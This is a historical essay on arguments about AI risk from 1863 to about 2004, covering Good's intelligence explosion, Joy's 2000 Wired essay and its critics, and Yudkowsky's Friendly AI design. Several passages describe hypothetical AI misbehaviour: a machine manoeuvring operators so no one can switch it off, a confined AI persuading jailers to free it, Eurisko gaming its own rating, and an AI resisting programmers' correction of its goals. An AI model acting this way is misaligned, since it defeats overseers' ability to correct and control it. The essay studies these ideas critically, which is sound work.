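# Early arguments about AI risk, and the case for taking unlikely catastrophes seriously, 2000 to 2009

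## What had been argued before 2000

Arguments about the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) start from the possibility that machines will one day be more intelligent than people and could end human history. Between 2000 and early 2009 a few writers developed these arguments at length, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher. In the same years other philosophers, economists and physicists were debating how much attention an unlikely catastrophe deserves. The two debates overlap because no machine more intelligent than people existed and nobody knew when one would, so anyone who wanted people to prepare had to explain why such an uncertain danger was worth the effort.

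Most of the ideas about AI were already old by 2000. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces them to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine before machines became the masters. He also quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines at some stage "to take control". Later writers took up a version by one of Turing's wartime colleagues.

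### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. He first set out his argument at the end of an IBM research report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Suppose, Good wrote, that engineers build a machine good enough to design machines, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars. They can put it to work designing a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will follow. The best-known statement came six years later from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. (Later writers mostly say "superintelligence", meaning an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field.) In steps, the argument runs:

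1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, that machine outdoes any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the machine is a better designer than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and the improvements do not run out until machines are far beyond human level.
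5. Therefore there will be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Good's conclusion depends on the improvements continuing without shrinking too quickly, but he never stated that premise. He went straight from "could design even better machines" to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the newest machine after fifty rounds is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. But if the easy improvements go first and the gain halves every round, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, the machines keep improving for ever and never get more than about 21 per cent past the first one. Good's definition of ultraintelligence is compatible with either outcome.

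Good knew about this gap. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), written between the two papers, he considered that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, in which case people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful". He suggested in a note that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business can grow too large to run. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, mostly because of a comparison with animals. He reasoned that once engineers had matched the inborn intelligence of a small lizard, a much larger budget would probably get them to a human baby, and only a little more money would get them to the baby Newton.

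Good's answer to a critic rested on the same assumption. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. This was a reasonable guess about how hard the next step would be, and Good presented it as a guess, calling it "fairly probable".

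I. J. Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1959 he expected a really useful artificial brain in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" before the end of the century. These errors count against his judgment of how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't settle what would happen once someone had built it. He was more accurate about the design. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and fluent in ordinary language, which describes the leading AI systems of the 2020s fairly well.

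An intelligence explosion need not be a disaster, but it could be one if people cannot control the machine. Good wrote in 1965 that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had been blunter in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He also expected little warning, because he thought no artificial brain would be of much use until it was nearly good enough to set off the explosion. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

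Even so, Good did not oppose the project. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. To estimate the machine's value, he took another writer's valuation of the economist John Maynard Keynes, at least 100,000 million pounds, and proposed a million times that. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

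### Small chances and large stakes

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He granted that the chance of such a machine arriving soon might be small. But he wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to think about them.

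This way of reasoning recurs throughout the debates of the following decades, and it rests on two ideas. One is *expected value*, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a family owns a house worth £300,000, and the chance that it burns down this year is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a fire contributes £300,000 × 0.001 = £300 to the expected loss, and the possibility of no fire contributes nothing. The expected loss is therefore £300 a year, even though the family loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000.

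An insurer needs to make a profit, so it might charge £400 a year. That leaves the family £100 a year worse off on average. Most people pay anyway, and reasonably so, because losing one's home is worse than the price of the house suggests. If the family would find it as bad as losing £500,000 in some less ruinous way, the expected loss is £500 and the policy is worth buying. Economists call value in this wider sense "utility", and Good cited the rule of maximising expected utility as the "principle of rationality". The family already thinks the house probably won't burn down, so a critic who tells them this gives them no reason to cancel.

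The other idea is *subjective probability*, a person's best current estimate of how likely something is, given what that person knows. Insurers can count past fires, but there are no past ultraintelligent machines to count, so any probability about them has to be subjective. Good belonged to the Bayesian school of statistics, whose members start from a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. According to a book extract in Gizmodo, he even gave the existence of God a small positive probability, since someone who starts from zero can never learn otherwise. He acknowledged in 1965 that the Bayesian view was a minority one among statisticians.

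Subjective probabilities let people reason about events with no track record, but the answer then depends heavily on the estimate. If the family's estimate of the risk of fire is a hundred times too high, the policy is a waste of money. The family could soon discover that mistake by checking records of house fires, but no such records existed for Good's machine.

### Minsky, Moravec and Vinge

Good advised giving the machines the aim of serving people. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why that might be hard. In his afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing detailed programs and instead tell computers what they wanted, leaving the machines to work out the means. He warned that the more methods a person leaves open to a servant, the more ways the servant has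 to carry out the order while doing something the person would have forbidden. His examples were old stories, including W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

Minsky thought that clearer instructions would help only up to a point. People like to believe that they have definite wishes and merely struggle to express them, but he regarded this as self-deception: "we simply aren't made that way". He thought the worst case was a goal-seeking program that could increase its own powers. With such a machine, he wrote, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for it to put its goals ahead of ours. He gave a good argument that instructing a machine has limits, but he only asserted that the slightest accident would be enough, with illustrations from science fiction. A reader could accept the argument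 and still think that ordinary engineering care would prevent such an accident.

In 1970, in another passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good considered the obvious remedy of switching the machine off and thought it too simple. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. The people in charge would accept a series of sensible-sounding recommendations until no one was left to switch it off. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

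Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the book *Mind Children* (1988) that people had very little choice but to build intelligent machines, although such machines threaten human existence. He thought that even machines no cleverer than people would have great advantages in any competition with them. But he also expected that sooner or later there would be a deadly virus or an asteroid, or the sun would expand, and that a larger and more capable culture could cope with larger disasters. Because larger disasters are also rarer, he concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

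The arithmetic behind that phrase is sound. If the risk of a fatal disaster stays at 1 per cent a century, disaster is certain in the long run. If growth halves the risk every century, the risks add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … per cent, which never exceeds 2 per cent, so the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The sum leaves out the risk from the machines themselves. On this reasoning, building them makes the culture safer only if they remove more danger than they add, and Moravec did not estimate either amount.

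Moravec may not have felt the need for one, because he counted intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. He foresaw a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He also described an operation that would move a human mind into a machine by cutting away the brain layer by layer. The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, called this vision "horrific". Moravec's case for pressing on is much weaker for readers who don't see the machines as heirs, and so can't accept human extinction as a kind of succession.

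Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had written *True Names*, presented the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because people's existing models of the world would no longer apply from then on. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the accelerating pace of technology in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part.

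Vinge admired Good's argument but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". The complaint was a little unfair, since Good had written about extermination in 1959. Vinge added arguments against the available ways of avoiding the danger. He thought governments could not stop the research, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban merely ensures "that someone else will get them first". He also rejected the engineer Eric Drexler's suggestion of locking the machine up. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the jailers. Given years to think, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Vinge expected rules built into the machine to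 fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the version without them.

The locked house example in Vinge's essay proves less than he claimed, because the prisoner's speed helps only if the jailers read the advice and act on it. The example does show a dilemma, since a machine whose advice nobody follows is safe but also useless.

Vinge thought physical extinction was possible, though not necessarily the most frightening outcome. He also allowed that the Singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before closing the gap. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" when describing what would follow a Singularity. The astronomer Martin Rees later placed him at or beyond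 "the visionary fringe". John Burden and colleagues find that scepticism reasonable in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), because these early writers had neither a formal theory nor observations to support such large claims.

### The Extropians list

The association that Good wanted by 1980 did not appear. The nearest thing to it in the 1990s was Extropians, an email list started in 1991. Its members were mostly transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, and they discussed AI, life extension, nanotechnology and copying minds into computers. In April 1997, for instance, a member forwarded Tom Easton's *Moravec's Mind Age* (1997), a review of Moravec's next book. Easton, the book columnist of the science fiction magazine *Analog*, had shelved the review when the publisher cancelled the book.

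Hanson joined the list when it began, Bostrom in 1995, and Yudkowsky as a teenager in the mid-1990s. In 1998 Hanson invited more than thirty people to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, and the discussion moved to the list after Vinge replied. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which aimed to build a safe superintelligence.

These people went on arguing with one another for the next decade, increasingly in public. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, opened in November 2006, and Hanson and Yudkowsky also wrote about AI there. LessWrong, a community forum, opened in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's posts from that blog as its starting material. It let a much larger group of readers join arguments that had been carried on by a handful of writers.

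## Bill Joy's warning in Wired, 2000, and the replies to it

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea that machines might replace people to far more readers than the Extropians list ever had. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could drive people to extinction, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. The critics who answered him at greatest length agreed that there were real dangers, but they doubted that anyone could stop the research or thought he had underestimated people's ability to protect themselves.

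### Copying, and weapons that need only knowledge

Joy compared the three technologies with nuclear weapons. A government that wanted an atomic bomb needed rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the new technologies would need neither: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." A small group, or one angry person, could then do damage that previously only a state could do.

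He also pointed out that engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots could all make copies of themselves. A bomb explodes once, "but one bot can become many". If a machine and each of its copies built one new copy a day, there would be more than a thousand machines after ten days and more than a billion after thirty. The size of the first release would hardly matter, because starting with a thousand machines would save only ten days.

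Joy feared that genetics could lead to a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family with a selective disease. He feared that nanotechnology could lead to "gray goo", Drexler's scenario in which artificial bacteria spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Neither disaster requires the thing that spreads to be intelligent. Joy also expected intelligent robots by about 2030, when he thought computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which implies a doubling about every eighteen months. He wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step to a robot species".

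These forecasts have a mixed record. Joy thought the breakthrough to machines that assemble products atom by atom was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come. He was also wrong about who would build powerful AI, since the leading systems of the 2020s came from companies with enormous data centres. He was closer to the truth about copying, because a finished AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

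### How people would lose out to robots

Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes people gaining near immortality by merging with machines. Joy felt sure Kurzweil was understating the danger. He was most troubled by a passage the book quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning".

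Kaczynski asked readers to suppose that machines can do everything better than people, and considered two cases:

- People let the machines make the decisions. Nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. The machines' decisions simply turn out better, so people rely on more and more of them, until society is too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".
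- A small elite keeps control of the machines. It no longer needs anyone else's labour, so it may exterminate the rest of humanity, let it die out through falling birth rates, or look after it as people look after domestic animals.

Good had also described people gradually losing the ability to switch a machine off, but his machine was scheming against its operators. In Kaczynski's account, people could lose that ability just because the machines were useful.

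Joy took an economic version of the argument from Moravec's later book *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected superior robots to displace people in the same way in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he thought governments could tax the robots and support everyone in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

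This argument is weakest on government, because Joy did not explain why a state with a growing income from taxes on robot industries would lose the power to collect them. Kaczynski's first case might supply a reason, since officials could also come to depend on the machines, but Joy did not connect the two arguments.

He took his probabilities from other people as well. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30 per cent or more, though Joy did not mention the time span. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a chance of failure of nearly half. Neither figure shows how much of the risk comes from robots. But if the estimates are anywhere near right, the risk is large enough to deserve attention without Good's argument that even a small chance does.

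### Relinquishment

Joy considered two other solutions before reaching his own. The first was to leave Earth, but most people would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The second was to build defences, such as the nanomachines that Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that these could attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought defences against all three technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies, though he gave little evidence beyond this example and the problems with missile defence.

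For Joy, the remaining option was *relinquishment*, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. By Joy's account, the United States realised that such weapons took enormous effort to invent but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Treaties banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed.

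The reasoning behind that decision fits Joy's case well, but the treaties fit it less well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The countries that did comply gave up a weapon but kept their knowledge of biology, whereas Joy wanted people to give up some of the knowledge itself, in fields where companies expected to make fortunes. He did not say which research should stop, but he recognised that giving it up would be difficult. He wrote that enforcement would require inspections "on an unprecedented scale", which would somewhat reduce privacy and commercial secrecy, and that scientists would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues.

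### The reception in March and April 2000

The essay made news before most people could read it. In the Washington Post article *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, published on 12 March, Garreau (2000) stressed that the warning came from a man who had invented much of the technology in question. Somebody forwarded the article the same day to SL4, an email list about the far future of technology. Three days later, in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) urged another list to take the essay seriously because Joy had "reputation capital to burn".

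Others in the industry were unmoved. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then on leave, told Markoff (2000) that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, usually by insisting that the next generation of it was "really different and really scary". Myhrvold's remark did not address Joy's explanation of what was different this time, though past false alarms are a reason for doubt. On 17 March, The Register (2000) called the essay a landmark and complained that sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation. By 5 April, Chaudhry (2000) was reporting in *Valley to Bill Joy* that Silicon Valley was "not impressed". Joy continued to press his case, and in October Dixon (2000), writing in *Manifest Technology*, counted at least one article or public talk a week.

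The most substantial early debate took place at Stanford University on 1 April, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" An attendee's report of the same title, from Ceptual Institute, puts the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. Hofstadter had left out anyone who thought intelligent machines impossible, so the speakers mostly disagreed about timing and danger. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, objected that software had not improved as fast as hardware. According to csy's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, he added that thirty-year forecasts had always failed unless they had a strong theory behind them.

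In a talk that appears in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", partly because, as Vinge argued, competitors would not give up the advantage. He also predicted that societies would develop immune systems. If someone released an engineered disease, he said, the people working on countermeasures would outnumber its makers by a thousand to one.

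Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, first wanted to know whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence, and called for more research on the question. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. According to a reader who commented on csy's summary, Joy then asked for a show of hands. About half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured attack and about a third thought it favoured defence. Merkle asked who thought the matter needed more study, and more than two thirds raised their hands. Much of the argument between Joy and his critics depends on this question, and nobody in the room had good evidence about it.

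### Kurzweil's case for defences

Kurzweil mocked Joy at Stanford with a fake press release announcing that Joy had stopped all his work on computers. Kurzweil (2000) was more respectful in his written reply, *Promise and Peril*, published that October. He accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers and said he often ended up defending it against sceptics, but he objected to giving up whole fields. Doing so, he argued, would mean telling people with cancer that treatments based on genetic engineering were cancelled. There was also no central nanotechnology project to close, because many separate industries were making things smaller for their own reasons. And a ban would drive the work underground, where the only experts would be terrorists and other "less responsible practitioners".

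The argument that banned research would go underground is a good one for work that one person can do in an ordinary laboratory. It is weaker for research that needs hundreds of specialists and expensive equipment, which is hard to hide. Kurzweil assumed that forbidden work would continue "unimpeded", but even a ban that some people evade can slow research, and the delay is useful if people use it to prepare. The objection about loss of freedom applies to both men's plans, since both involved a good deal of surveillance. Kurzweil's list of protections includes computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

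He wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead of broad bans. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that researchers agree never to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Merkle had designed a scheme in which each machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that a stray machine can't multiply. These are sensible precautions against gray goo, and they would let most nanotechnology go ahead. They offer much less protection against a robot as clever as its designers, which might work out the instructions for itself.

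Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences work. Viruses copy themselves, and people once feared that they would wreck computer networks, but he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and replied that people would work far harder to stop something that did.

Engineers learned to stop computer viruses by watching them spread, repairing the damage and trying again. That method works for dangers that first appear in a small, survivable form, and Joy argued that the first gray goo accident might not be survivable. Glenn Reynolds, a board member of the Foresight Institute, came closer to answering this objection. The institute reported at the time that he accepted that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have the advantage early on, but thought people could contain them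 once the technology matured. If he was right, the order in which inventions arrive matters a great deal, an idea that Bostrom later developed as differential technological development.

### Brown and Duguid on what society does

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked how people respond to technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) compared him with the forecasters of the 1950s who expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried people living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid thought the same was happening to genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier and now faced boycotts.

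Each example is less reassuring than it seems. Governments can regulate nuclear plants because they are large, few and easy to find, and run on a rare material. Joy had said that the new technologies would lack those features. The public also turned against nuclear power partly because of accidents it had survived. Farmers were growing the crops on several times as much land two decades later.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added a better argument, that self-replication depends on the environment. A tropical seaweed was spreading across the Mediterranean floor because it had found a suitable place with no predators, while the artificial replicators of the time worked only in carefully controlled surroundings. A virus that kills its victims too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. So people can fight a replicator by changing its environment, as they did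 with sanitation. This is a serious objection to gray goo, but it is less reassuring about an engineered disease, which could kill a great many people before it ran out of hosts.

Brown and Duguid also recalled Thomas Malthus, who expected population to double every twenty-five years while food supplies grew far more slowly. At that rate, the population would have grown 256-fold in two centuries. Instead it grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Brown and Duguid thought prophets like Malthus help to prevent the disasters they predict, because societies respond to the warning. They accepted that, on this view, Joy was right to raise the alarm, but they wanted the response to come from new institutions rather than from individual scientists refusing to work.

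Their argument about robots has held up worst. In 2000 they wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. The following year they cited a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where experts, asked to rate the possibility that robots will eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, collectively answered zero. Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, gave another reason for calm in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*: he didn't see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. By 2026 AI systems conversed fluently and learned a great deal from examples, and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

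### Why would a robot do harm?

Joy also never explained why an intelligent machine would have harmful goals, a gap these critics mostly passed over. People can drift into dependence or poverty without any hostile machine, but a robot species that competes with humanity needs such an explanation, because its designers might simply build robots that don't want to compete. Joy doubted this mainly because he had struggled for decades to make software reliable, and he thought people "tend to overestimate our design abilities". That is a reason to expect faults, but most faulty programs crash or give wrong answers, and Joy needed a further argument to show why a fault would set a machine against people. Minsky had sketched one in 1984.

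According to the Ceptual Institute report, Joy worried at Stanford that machines had no values to guide their behaviour. A commenter on csy's summary was more optimistic, starting from much the same premise. The commenter wrote that people are greedy and cling to life because evolution made them so, and that machines will have no drive to survive unless somebody gives them one. Designers could therefore keep a machine's motives fixed, in the commenter's view, and let everything else about it evolve.

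Joy's emphasis on copying suggests a reply he did not develop. If robots copy themselves with small variations, the versions that make more copies will become more common, and after enough generations most robots will behave as if they wanted to spread. Fixing the robots' motives would prevent this only if the copying is accurate and every designer does it. The commenter expected that some designers wouldn't, but trusted the rest of the world to overpower their machines.

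In the organism.earth transcript, Moravec roughly outlines how to give a robot acceptable motives. It would learn from signals of good and bad, accept a spoken "don't do that", and run simulations to predict what will upset the people around it. A robot that learns this way can avoid disapproval by hiding its mistakes as well as by not making them.

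## The Singularity Institute and the design of a friendly AI, 2000 to 2004

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most detailed early answer to the question Joy had left open, why an intelligent machine would do harm. He had started out wanting to build such a machine as fast as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000), then twenty years old, shared Joy's fear of nanotechnology but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought somebody had to create a superintelligence before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology, and he set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005.

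### A plan to build it first

Yudkowsky planned to engineer the intelligence explosion that Good had described. A team would write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Volunteers would write the core program as open-source software. Companies would then pay for further progress, because AI tools would make ordinary programming cheaper. Yudkowsky thought the project would be safest if politicians did not interfere and supercomputer suppliers would "either believe or turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. If new laws got in the way, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

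Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race, and that AI was the best protection against it. The seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", which would protect people only if it decided well.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute took that name in 2012). Its tax filings gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Within weeks he declared much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team might need fewer resources than he had supposed, so there might be no need to start an industry first. The change did not come from greater caution.

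The institute's supporters and critics argued on SL4, the email list where someone had posted the news of Joy's essay. The list opened in February 2000, and its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a view of the future is. From 2002 Yudkowsky also ran a few role-play tests of whether people could keep an AI confined, and in the first ones they let it out.

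### Supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky's theory of friendliness began as a short supplement to a technical paper, but it took him eight months and grew to twice the length of the paper (Yudkowsky 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), came out in June 2001. It defined a "Friendly" AI as one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected them to fail in the long run.

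Yudkowsky was designing for a fast takeoff, in which an AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours and soon has nanotechnology of its own. He compared this to designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He also argued that an AI running a traffic system could kill a few million people, whereas a superintelligence could kill all six billion then alive. A 0.1 per cent chance of the second disaster therefore has the same expected death toll as the certainty of a disaster that kills six million. He said he wasn't a strict utilitarian who would go by the arithmetic alone, but he thought people should consider the stakes as well as the odds when choosing what to prepare for. His case for preparing for a fast takeoff didn't depend on this argument, since he considered one the most likely outcome.

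Like the optimistic commenter on the Stanford symposium, he didn't expect an AI to have selfish drives of its own, but this didn't reassure him. More computing power helps with many goals, so an AI with almost any of them has a reason to turn the whole solar system into computers. It would hold back only if its goals gave some weight to what is already there, such as people.

Yudkowsky's design starts from the difference between a *supergoal*, which the AI wants for its own sake, and a *subgoal*, which it wants only as a means. (Most writers now call these final and instrumental goals.) A subgoal is worth only as much as the AI expects it to contribute to the supergoal. In his example, an AI assigns 100 points to making a loud noise. After watching a thunderstorm, it becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes of light cause noise, and it expects a flash to work 95 per cent of the time if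 that is true. Flashing its monitor is then worth 100 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 points, minus a 1-point penalty for the flash. It tries this and hears nothing, so its confidence drops to 17 per cent. After a second failure, its confidence falls to about 1 per cent, and the expected gain from another flash is smaller than the penalty. The AI stops flashing because it valued flashes only as a means of making noise.

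In a Friendly AI, Friendliness would be the only supergoal. The AI would want everything else, including its own improvement, because it expected people to benefit. Yudkowsky used this structure to answer a common worry, which he called a "subgoal stomp". For example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, and the AI turns the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the proof.

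Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In one, the AI has the right supergoal but fails to foresee what its plan would do to people. He thought that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice, and that smaller mistakes of the same kind would turn up in the laboratory first. In the other, the programmers make the proof itself the supergoal, so the AI foresees the deaths but has no reason to avoid them. He dismissed this as "sheer gibbering stupidity". His first answer is fairly convincing, but the second dismisses the problem too quickly. Competent programmers could make a subtler version of the same mistake by giving the AI a supergoal that sounds like Friendliness but leaves out something important.

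### Tampering and correction

A self-improving AI might also change its goals or its measure of success. Yudkowsky gave a real example from the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated them by their results. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program came up with something valuable. He stopped this by putting some of the code beyond the program's reach. Yudkowsky thought such protection would work only for a while, because a mature seed AI could rewrite any part of itself, so the AI would have to have no wish to cheat.

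In his view this depends on how the AI represents its goal, and he compared three ways:

- The AI aims at whatever it has stored under the name "Friendliness". It can then succeed by storing something easier there.
- The AI aims at a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. It has no reason to swap the description for an easier one, but it will also resist programmers who find a mistake in it.
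- The AI aims at the thing that the description is an attempt to describe. An easier description would not bring it any closer to that thing, and a better one would.

To show what is wrong with a fixed description, he imagined an AI with three supergoals that it regards as certain. Its programmers want to remove the third. The AI stops them, because its future self will then pursue all three of its present goals instead of two. To do this, it needs only the ability to compare two futures by its present goals, not an instinct for self-preservation.

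Yudkowsky preferred the third way, which he called "external reference semantics", but he didn't think it was enough. In a series of comic dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it gets ready to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. A second version also has the goal of satisfying the programmer, so it offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. A third accepts the programmer's correction but has already transformed the Midwest, and only the fourth asks before it acts.

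### A worked example

Suppose a university asks a Friendly AI to check a long calculation, and the AI finds that it could finish much sooner by borrowing a hospital's computers. Fulfilling the request is a subgoal of Friendliness, and getting more computers is a subgoal of fulfilling the request. The AI is 90 per cent sure that the plan is harmless. The plan gains 10 points if it is harmless and loses 50 if it isn't. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so an AI that never considered asking would take the computers.

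Yudkowsky gave figures for how the programmer would respond if the AI asked first. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the plan is harmless in 90,000, and the programmer mistakenly objects in 9 of those. It is harmful in the other 10,000, and the programmer objects in 9,000. An objection therefore raises the probability of harm from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent (9,000 ÷ 9,009), and the AI drops the plan. If the AI asks first and goes ahead only when the programmer doesn't object, it carries out 89,991 harmless plans and 1,000 harmful ones. Its average score is about 8.5 points, more than twice what it would get by going ahead without asking. This gives the AI a good reason to ask, and not to disable the keyboard on which the programmer types the answer.

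The result depends on how sure the AI is to begin with. If it starts out 99.999 per cent sure that the plan is harmless, the same objection raises the probability of harm to only about 8 per cent. The AI will still judge the plan worth carrying out and treat the objection as a mistake. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but otherwise the programmers lose the ability to correct the AI just when it is most badly mistaken. Yudkowsky proposed adding rules with no exceptions, such as never concealing anything from the programmers, for cases where a young AI is more likely to break the rule wrongly than rightly. But the AI must also keep accepting those rules as it rewrites itself.

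The figures also depend on the AI trusting its programmers, which at first it would do because they told it to. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular, but pointed out that the AI could test their reliability later. He therefore insisted that they be honest. If they say they are 99 per cent certain but are right only 80 per cent of the time, the AI will learn to read "99" as "80". He also admitted that he had chosen figures of this kind arbitrarily, and nobody had an AI on which to test the design.

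### Hibbard, Goertzel and Muehlhauser

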